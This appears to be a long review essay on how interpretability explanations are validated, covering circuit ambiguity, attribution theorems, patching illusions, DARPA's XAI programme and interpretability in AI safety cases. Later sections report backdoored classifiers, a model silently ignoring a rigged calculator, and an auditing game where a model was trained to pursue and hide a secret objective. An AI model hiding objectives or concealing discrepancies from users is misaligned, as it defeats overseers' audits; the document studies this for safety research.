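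Other networks, like the XOR network, also had many valid explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts leave out networks where the search found no valid explanation.

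It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which are far larger than these networks and also do far more things. Ambiguity grew with network size, but it shrank when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. In a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may mislead, but they want anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models to show why.

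### What a feature attribution leaves open

Suppose a lending model scores applicants by income alone, and a feature-attribution method explains each score by comparing the applicant with someone who has no income. Two versions of the model both give 0.2 at an income of zero and 0.6 at 50,000. If the attributions must add up to the difference in scores, income gets 0.4 in both versions. But around 50,000, the first version's score is rising with income, while the second's peaked at 40,000 and is falling. An applicant who earns 50,000 therefore can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would raise their score.

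Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model only adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

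SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input near a given example. Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly answers "rises", and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly answers "falls", each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

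Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is the best this limit allows. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the example, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

The theorem has two further conditions. The input must vary continuously around the example, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. The set of possible models must also be flexible enough for their behaviour to vary freely away from the example, as it can in neural networks. Linear models lack this flexibility, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not a complete method and reliably shows whether a small enough change in an input affects the output.

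This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. They proved that for suitable baselines the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments with trained networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at showing which way to move an input and whether it mattered. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

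To score these experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers by changing one input in small steps and recording the output. Anyone who can run the model can do the same, and they recommend it. The answer to the question about income is therefore easy to check. The ambiguity arises because the attribution reduces the model's behaviour to one number, so the theorem is no reason to skip testing attributions.

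### Maps that can find any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best method in MIB's variable track, learns a rotation of a network's activations. It is based on causal abstraction, which holds that an algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching changes in the network. A rotation is a linear map, but this definition does not require linearity.

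Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the idea is empty, because researchers could match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. They assume that the network solves the task, has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and can produce every output from every layer. They also assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that no two inputs give the same activations at any layer. Because of this last assumption, a flexible enough map can itself carry out the algorithm that researchers attribute to the network. It can work like a lookup table that goes from the activations to the input, from the input to what the algorithm would do, and from there to activations that produce the required output.

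In practice, such maps also succeeded where the network could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues searched Pythia language models for a variable that records the order of the names in a sentence, which determines which name correctly completes it. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map was almost perfect at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

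Ordinary held-out sentences did not expose the problem, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were missing from the map's training data. Researchers who use flexible maps could easily adopt this stricter split, which is close to what a careful builder of predictive models would do anyway.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that models store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never resolved it, though they proposed control tasks as one answer.

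### A pathway that only the experiment switches on

Linear maps can mislead in another way, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated. Researchers often test a direction v in a model's activations by patching along it. They run the model on two sentences, with activations a and b, and change b only along v:

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v,

where v has length 1. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that v stores whatever differs between the sentences.

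Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). The first coordinate differs between the sentences, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second would change the output if it moved, but it is 0 for both sentences. Patching along either coordinate alone has no effect on the output. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives

b′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

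The output changes because the second coordinate has moved. The experiment has activated a pathway that is dormant on ordinary sentences, which makes it look as if the diagonal stores the difference between the sentences.

Makelov and colleagues reported such a direction in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to choosing names. They reported others in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact through weights that don't seem to store it. They also found a direction that did appear to carry the order of the names, and supported this finding with further experiments on how the model uses that direction.

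Several of the researchers behind DAS reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as discoveries about how a network arranges its activations. They argue that ordinary inputs also vary in ways that don't affect the output, so a genuine representation may well include some of that variation.

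Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions wrongly classifies good directions as illusions. The test removes the part of a direction v that cannot affect the output and patches along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, v counts as an illusion. They apply the test to a toy network from the original paper, with hidden units x, 0 and x and output weights 0, 2 and 1, so that the output is x. The third unit plainly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5, but patching only the remaining part gives 1.8, so the test counts this direction as an illusion.

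This counterexample doesn't seem to work. The remaining part has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 again and the test no longer counts against the third unit. Wu and colleagues mention that the original test included rescaling, but say this makes the apparent illusion larger.

Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the suspect directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 completes 91.6% of such sentences correctly. They reasonably interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find much. Makelov and colleagues had used a more lenient measure, the change in the gap between the two names' scores.

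The rest of the disagreement depends on what someone claims about v. A dormant pathway is a serious problem for a researcher who claims that the model uses v on ordinary sentences, but not for one who only wants to control the output.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The three-rung ladder from Joshi and colleagues' audit of papers is meant to distinguish such claims. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, which users sometimes get around with specially written prompts called jailbreaks.

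| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
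| Counterfactual: for one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work on other prompts |

Calling a component "the mechanism" implies that it is necessary and has no alternative, but an ordinary patching experiment shows neither. In the two-pathway network, forcing A to 1 can change the output, so A gives some control over it even though A isn't necessary.

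Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations alone, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To say what would have happened if the model had represented a request as harmful, researchers need to know which activations make up that representation and which others to hold fixed.

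Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A zebra finch's song breaks down when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but eventually recovers if they permanently destroy that region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depend on this one. Language models also partly compensate when researchers remove some of their components. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which operation they think a component performs, then predict where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

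### Simplicity, realism and descriptive statistics

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they choose between them by simplicity and other virtues, such as how much a theory unifies. Interpretability researchers can do the same, and this works well when one circuit has ten components and another has a thousand. It didn't work in the small networks, where Méloux and colleagues looked for sparse circuits and still had many left. They also ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In the two-pathway network, choosing the smallest circuit excluded the right answer.

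A realist about mechanisms would say that a network runs one particular computation, so one explanation must be true even if others also pass the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this, but points out that a realist still needs evidence to identify the true explanation. Realism is also more convincing for the full computation, which the weights already describe, than for a summary, which has to leave something out. Two summaries may both be correct, or the evidence may support only a vaguer one. For example, Hu and colleagues cite a finding that the unstable features of sparse autoencoders can occupy reproducible subspaces, so a claim about the subspace could hold up even if claims about single features do not.

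Bordt and colleagues avoid the problem by treating explanations as descriptive statistics. They don't expect any one statistic to be the true summary, but they do look for a clear meaning. A good sign of one is that independent attempts to make an idea precise turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s but not with the "importance" of an input. They prefer counterfactual explanations, such as the nearest input that would get a different label, because it is obvious what question these answer.

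*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for claims about what a model outputs, but objects that many researchers claim a component carries out a certain step, which is a claim about interventions. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because the average effect of switching off a component is also a statistic with a clear meaning. They conflict only when someone claims, based on that number, to have found the mechanism.

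### Many classifiers, one score

Different prediction models often perform equally well too. Two animal classifiers with different weights may each get 910 of 1,000 photographs right, but the tie doesn't change how accurate either one is.

The tie between the two classifiers matters when their builders claim more than test accuracy. If one classifier relies on ears and the other on leashes, they may do equally well on the test photographs but very differently on photographs of strays. The builders can't tell from the test score which classifier will keep working, just as researchers can't tell from a circuit's score on ordinary inputs which components the network needs.

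Once researchers fix the questions and the error measure, an explanation's expected error is as well defined as a classifier's. The circuit {A} has an error of 0 on ordinary inputs and 0.2 when interventions are included, regardless of how {B} scores. Researchers can therefore publish such scores and compare them with those of null models, even when a tie between explanations is unavoidable. Non-identifiability is a good reason not to promise a unique explanation, but it can't explain why Mainali and Weber found no evaluation of the explanations in 81% of applied papers.

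Choosing the questions is harder for explanations than for predictions. The builders of an animal classifier can sample the photographs that people upload. Researchers have no similar supply of questions about the inside of a network, so they have to decide which interventions count, and their choice can determine which explanation they accept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers no rule for choosing, but it asks researchers to report their choice so that readers can see when a short list of candidate explanations was assumed rather than found.

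## Historical and social reasons for the difference

Ties between explanations may be unavoidable, but researchers can still run tests, and many have not. The remaining reasons must lie in how people funded, organised and published the work. Some researchers have blamed the lack of a referee, developers who judge their own explanations, a split between research communities, and customers and funders who wanted explanations too early. Others reply that the field is young and should explore first.

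The evidence for these accounts is uneven. DARPA's documents record what its explanation programme required, and a small count shows how developers tested their methods. But most of the evidence about demand and the history of the split comes from people who took part.

### A referee without a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka write that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the common task framework the norm in AI. Researchers in language processing remember it similarly, though they date the change later. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history that draws on interviews, senior researchers recall early DARPA grants as "patient money" that required no deliverables. One credits the change to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001 and whose attitude was "show me the metrics". DARPA had already tied speech recognition funding to scores in 1986,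 so this account probably describes the spread of the practice, not its start. Others say that newcomers from statistics brought benchmarks with them, or that the community had become too large to follow progress through personal contacts. These memories can't establish whether benchmarks would have spread without DARPA.

A powerful funder was apparently not enough to do the same for explanations. DARPA tried with its XAI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Under the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), developers would spend 18 months demonstrating their systems on problems of their own choice, then 30 months testing them on common problems defined by a government evaluator. The evaluator would also test existing machine learning techniques to provide baselines. The programme manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to bidders the day after the call.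 In his slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), he urged them to avoid problems tailored to a single project and to consider ones that might grow into an open international competition. The programme was not short of money. Gunning expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year, which would come to between $35 million and $88 million over four years for the 11 teams that DARPA eventually funded.

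Gunning listed five kinds of measurement:

- **Satisfaction:** how clear and useful users say the explanation is.
- **Mental model:** whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do.
- **Task performance:** whether users make better decisions.
- **Trust:** whether users rely on the system when they should.
- **Correctability**, for extra credit: whether users can find and correct its errors.

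DARPA's evaluation plan was much more demanding than those in most XAI papers, since it included both forward simulation and real tasks. But none of its five measures directly tests faithfulness. The history of the field may help explain the omission. DARPA's call cites work on explaining AI systems from as early as 1975, when programs followed explicit rules and could print a trace of their steps. Such a trace is faithful by construction, so researchers mainly had to find out whether people could use it. Explanations of neural networks are not guaranteed to be faithful.

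In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha agree that an automatic measure would be convenient, but insist that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation is effective. David Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, and had opened the public archive of datasets as a doctoral student in 1987, so the programme had people who understood benchmarks. Its experiments compared users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none, and also included a standard system that could not produce explanations.

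The plan for common problems seems to have weakened over time. Gunning's progress report from November 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still includes them, with candidates such as the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator and questions about films. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator had selected the problems for the second phase together. Matt Turek, a later programme manager, summarised the results in July 2021 in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. His slides report studies with 12,700 participants but no ranking of the teams on a common problem. A short talk might leave out a ranking, but the programme did not give the field an equivalent of ImageNet.

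According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough, and they helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading them could also make performance worse. Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings. The same slides give exact scores for a technique that used explanations to correct an image classifier. For example, the classifier's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs.

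The project closest to a common task concerned "poisoned" classifiers, which give wrong answers when a hidden trigger is present. The right answer is known because somebody planted the trigger. DARPA's researchers worked on these classifiers with TrojAI, a separate government programme. Turek reports that a person using an XAI tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020 did on their own.

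*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) at the company Charles River Analytics, concludes that explanations need to be highly tailored to their setting, which is one reason shared problems might suit them badly. It also reports that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and were slow to give them up. This is one team's experience, but if it is typical, an explanation method's success on a shared problem would be little evidence that it works in other uses.

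DARPA's XAI programme had a funder and a neutral evaluator, but not a score that a computer could calculate in minutes. A funder can require teams to use such a score but can't easily create one. Speech researchers could test a system every hour, whereas an XAI team had to recruit people for each test. If the 12,700 participants were spread evenly over the 11 teams, each team had about 1,150 for the whole programme.

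A score that is easy to obtain also has drawbacks. Eriksson and colleagues describe an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks push researchers towards small improvements on proven methods, and helped deep learning crowd out approaches such as Bayesian networks after about 2014. If DARPA had ranked the teams on user satisfaction in 2017, researchers might have spent years trying to make people like the explanations more.

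### Developers as their own judges

Just after the programme began, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warned in *Explainable AI* that researchers were building explanations for themselves. They took the idea from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for people like themselves.

They went through the "Related Work" list on the website of an XAI workshop, which the organisers had compiled from readers' suggestions. They left out one of the 23 entries, a survey of psychology, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Only four of the remaining 14 used data on human behaviour to evaluate their explanations. At most six of the 17 cited research on how people explain things, and just one based its algorithm on it.

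Four of the 14 papers that Miller and colleagues surveyed tested explanations on people. The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%, and they call their survey only illustrative. Their result is compatible with the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found in a much larger sample. The count shows that developers seldom ran such tests, but not what they relied on instead.

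Having users evaluate explanations would not solve the problem either, because they would be poor judges of faithfulness. Miller and colleagues cite research in which people judged an explanation more by whether it was useful and relevant than by whether the cause was likely to be true. People also preferred simple explanations to more probable ones.

Pictures make the problem worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that a striking image can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the image is accurate. Edges attract people's attention, so saliency methods that resemble edge detectors produce maps that look right to their developers. The paper cites two experiments in which people tried to predict what a model would do. Saliency maps did not help in one and helped only weakly in the other.

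Researchers often illustrate a neuron by having a computer search for the image that should activate it most. If the neuron responds most strongly to random static, like the picture on an untuned television, the search may produce a plain grey square. Anyone who saw only that image would have quite the wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

If pictures are a large part of the problem, researchers should have applied stricter tests sooner to methods that produce numbers. The dates fit loosely, but two methods are too few to establish a pattern. Gradient saliency maps, which are pictures, became popular around 2014, and Adebayo and colleagues tested them on networks with randomized weights in 2018. Language researchers began using probes, which produce numbers, around 2016, and by 2018 some were comparing the results with those from probes on random networks.

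### The same debate in two communities

Dissatisfaction with saliency maps helped start mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which researchers had begun to distrust. Olah's group was then at OpenAI and worked on image classifiers, where the approach was new. Several of its members moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, turned to language models.

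Another community had already been studying what happens inside language models for about five years. Its members trained probes, examined single neurons and altered activations to see what changed. They had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. Many newcomers did not know about this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability began with work from 2021 or 2022. One influential guide traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

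The newcomers then repeated several of the older community's debates, including the one over baselines. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and control tasks followed. SAEs became popular in 2023, and Heap and colleagues tested them on random transformers in 2025. The newcomers also returned to the question of whether a model uses the information that a method finds. Researchers had used interventions to check probe results since 2018, and in 2024 others were asking for the same check on SAE features.

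These dates are easy to check, but they don't prove that the separation between the communities caused the delay. Much of the evidence for that consists of complaints on social media, such as a researcher's remark that it was time to "reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and they sorted papers by their authors' backgrounds and networks because the methods no longer differed much. Each community took about two years to try a random baseline, though the newer one could have used one from the start if its researchers had read the older papers.

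### Threads, forums and reviewers

Mechanistic interpretability also developed largely outside academic publishing. Its first articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 in the Circuits thread on Distill, an online journal. Distill peer-reviewed its regular articles, but Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the thread as a series of blog posts. Anthropic publishes the successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread, on its own website. The company's researchers have sometimes invited outsiders to comment on an article or replicate it, and have published the responses alongside it. These responses can be more informative than an unpublished anonymous review, but no independent editor can reject an article.

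Until mid-2023, researchers shared most other work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI research. Others avoided the language-processing conferences, where reviewers were most likely to know the older work, because of a preprint rule that has since changed.

Lan and colleagues credit open online communities with many of the field's advances. A newcomer with little computing power can ask an expert a question directly, follow a free course and post a partial result that no conference would accept. Researchers also constantly argue about methods there. But a useful criticism may be buried in a chat log or disappear when somebody deletes the thread, so the next reader of the original article never sees it.

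A lack of peer review does not fully explain weak validation. Peer-reviewed papers have the same problem, because reviewers insist on a test only if they expect one. The papers that Nauta and colleagues found to offer only anecdotes had all passed peer review at leading conferences. Lan and colleagues point out that both of the conflicting papers on permutations had also passed peer review.

### Buyers who cannot check

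*Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (Verma and Dickerson, 2021) reports, from industry experience in finance, healthcare and start-ups, that companies wanted explanations partly because of regulation and partly to protect their reputations. Many people believed that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gave them a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Some legal scholars disagreed because the law's wording was too imprecise. Enforcement was also lax.

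*Pitfalls of Explainable ML* complains that companies had too little incentive to adopt explanations widely, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that demand for explanations grew faster than the methods. Both can be true if customers and regulators wanted an explanation but rarely asked whether it was right. A bank that only has to give a regulator some reasons for refusing a loan gains little by paying to check them.

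Even a careful buyer would have had trouble comparing explanation methods. Verma and Dickerson say there was no quantitative way to determine whether LIME or a close variant, xLIME, was more useful for a given purpose. They knew of several attempts at benchmarks, including a 2018 competition from the credit-scoring company FICO, but found that people needed expert knowledge of the subject to judge the explanations. Buyers of speech recognition, by contrast, could count the wrong words. Strong demand probably raises standards much more when buyers can check what they get.

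Documentary evidence suggests that funders wanted explanations before the methods were ready. In its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA described explainable AI as essential for users of the coming generation of AI systems. It also said that none of the promising techniques it listed was a complete solution, yet it expected demonstrations within 18 months.

Much of the demand for mechanistic interpretability came from people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants. A training programme called MATS became a common way into the field for people from outside machine learning. As money and students arrived, established researchers began to call their own work "mechanistic" too. Funding therefore attracted people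 and changed what they called their research. Nobody has compared the evidence that safety funders and other funders asked for, so this history doesn't show that safety funders accepted weaker evidence.

### How long a field may explore

Lan and colleagues argue that a new field benefits from being free-form, because nobody yet knows what good practice looks like. They don't blame anyone for the lack of standards in mechanistic interpretability, but they argue that the field now has enough experience to begin setting rules. Potts is less eager to set them, and in 2025 still wanted the field to continue in a "creative, chaotic way", with careful theory alongside wild experiments.

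The history of prediction gives some support to the view that explanation methods need more time to develop standard tests. Almost three decades passed between Highleyman's handwriting work and DARPA's common scores for speech, so a few years without a standard test for SAEs is not long by comparison. But the handwriting researchers set samples aside for testing from the start, and equally simple checks have been available for explanation methods. For example, researchers can scramble a network's weights and see whether the explanations change, without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

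Leavitt and Morcos agree that research can start from intuition, but they object to researchers who never turn the intuition into a falsifiable claim. Suppose a heat map suggests that a classifier recognises dogs by their ears. A researcher could test this idea on ordinary photographs by predicting that the classifier will make more mistakes when dogs wear hats that cover their ears, but not when they have no leashes. If the hats make no difference, the idea is probably wrong, even if the map looks convincing.

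In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they link each requirement to a use. An engineer who wants to repair a known fault needs a claim that an experiment could refute. Someone looking for bad reasoning behind correct answers needs a finding that holds up on different inputs. Someone trying to prevent future failures needs an explanation that predicts them.

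One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish in the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in their sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. To tell which, researchers need sentences about female doctors and male nurses, because more sentences of the same kind would fit both explanations.

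Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three requirements. They think causal and mechanistic work comes closer than heat maps to the standard set by Leavitt and Morcos, so the field may have improved while it explored. But they argue from selected cases and don't measure whether claims that meet their requirements hold up longer. The recent calls for rigour are also not fully independent, because Fazl Barez co-wrote Lee and colleagues' paper, Lan and colleagues' proposal, and the 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety.

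Attention, which meets none of the three requirements in their ratings, had already been through a dispute in 2019. A model with attention combines the activations hᵢ for the words of a text into a weighted average,

c = Σ αᵢhᵢ,

where the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Researchers often displayed the weights as shading over the words and treated the darkest words as the model's reasons.

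Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this in "Attention is not Explanation". In text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design, they found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. This is possible because each word's activation in such a network also carries information about its neighbours. In the extreme case where every hᵢ is the same, c is the same for any choice of weights. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed attention weights and checked whether the decision changed. They also found that the weights were an unreliable guide to what mattered.

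Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, which doesn't show that a trained model could have used those weights consistently. They proposed stricter tests, including replacing the learned weights with equal ones, retraining with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway, and training a complete model to make similar predictions with different attention. On some datasets, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so those datasets could not show whether attention explained anything. Where they did find convincing alternative weights, those weights performed poorly when tested in a simpler model.

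All three papers appeared in 2019, at conferences that the same researchers follow. They did not settle what "explanation" means, but they gave later researchers specific baselines to run. Other researchers improved the measure by taking the length of each word's activation vector into account. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the average, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5.

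Saphra and Wiegreffe write that mechanistic interpretability researchers still present attention patterns as explanations, but more often confirm them with causal experiments. Wiegreffe took part in the dispute and nobody has counted the papers, so the claim that standards rose is partly a participant's judgement. People kept exploring despite the criticism, and three years later researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding where it last occurred and attending to what came next.

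## What this means for safety arguments

Researchers exploring a network can be wrong about a circuit for a few years without doing much harm. But if a company cites the same circuit as a reason to release a powerful model, a mistake could hurt people outside the company. A company can present such reasons in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

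### Where interpretability could enter

A safety case has four parts. The examples are adapted from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who do not present it as a sufficient case.

| Part | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the argument holds | Anyone with an account can use the model, and an AI monitor reports suspicious use to staff |
| Objective | What counts as safe enough | The yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million |
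| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model lacks the ability to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Results that support the claims, and how the developer obtained them | Capability tests and reports by outside testers |

The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Safety cases have a validation problem too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, and that critics say they give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well.

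The simplest safety argument, used in the table, is that the model is unable to do serious harm. If it is able to, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try. Interpretability could help with both arguments. Before release, a developer could inspect the model's internals and report finding no harmful goal. During use, a monitor could read the model's activations and alert staff when something looks wrong. After an incident, evidence from the model's internals could help explain what happened, and so support the developer's claim to have fixed the cause.

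### Findings that someone can check another way

A method that often makes mistakes can still produce useful findings, as long as people can confirm them by other means. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic investigated this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses two modified copies of the model:

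1. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and produces ĥ, its best reconstruction of h.
3. Training rewards both copies for bringing ĥ closer to h.

The score is the share of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score shows how much the description helps the second copy, but not whether the description is true. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the company can't check a description directly.

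Many NLA descriptions contain false statements. For example, an NLA may name a king when describing a passage about a historical dynasty that never mentions him. The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

The NLA was still useful for the language problem. Its descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any. This made the team suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the data, and anyone who reads them can accept the finding without trusting the NLA.

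In another case, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. A second method, which traces the influence of SAE features on the output, supported this account. This agreement is weaker confirmation than a faulty data file, because both methods interpret the same model's activations and could be wrong for the same reason.

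### What a clean result is worth

If a method finds nothing, there is no finding to confirm, and the value of the result depends on how often the method misses flaws. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and that the method raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. It will then pass 810 of the 900 sound models. If it catches 80% of flaws, it also passes 20 flawed models, so the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is 20/830, or 2.4%. If it catches only 20% of flaws, it passes 80 flawed models, and the chance is 80/890, or 9%. In general,

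P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the chance of a flaw before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

| Flaws the method catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |

In the top row, the method raises alarms equally often on flawed and sound models, so its result carries no information. Reducing false alarms would hardly help a developer who relies on a clean result. With a detection rate of 80%, eliminating them would lower the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed only from 2.4% to 2.2%.

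If nobody has measured the detection rate, a clean result could correspond to any value in the middle column. A reviewer who treats the system as unsafe until shown otherwise has no reason to assume the detection rate is 80%.

A safety case can depend on whether the chance of a hidden flaw after a clean audit is 2.4% or 9%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a fragment of an argument about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Suppose one component is "the model has no hidden flaw", and it rests on a clean audit. If the audit method detects 80% of flaws, confidence in that component is 97.6%, and the other six need about 99.6% each. If it detects only 20%, confidence in that component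 is 91%, so the conclusion can't reach 95% even if the other six are certain.

This calculation treats the components as independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might help. They also found it hard to assign credible probabilities at all, so the calculation is better for finding a weak component than for confirming that one is strong.

### Auditing games

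To measure a detection rate, researchers need models with flaws that they know about but the auditors don't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which they trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on most of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

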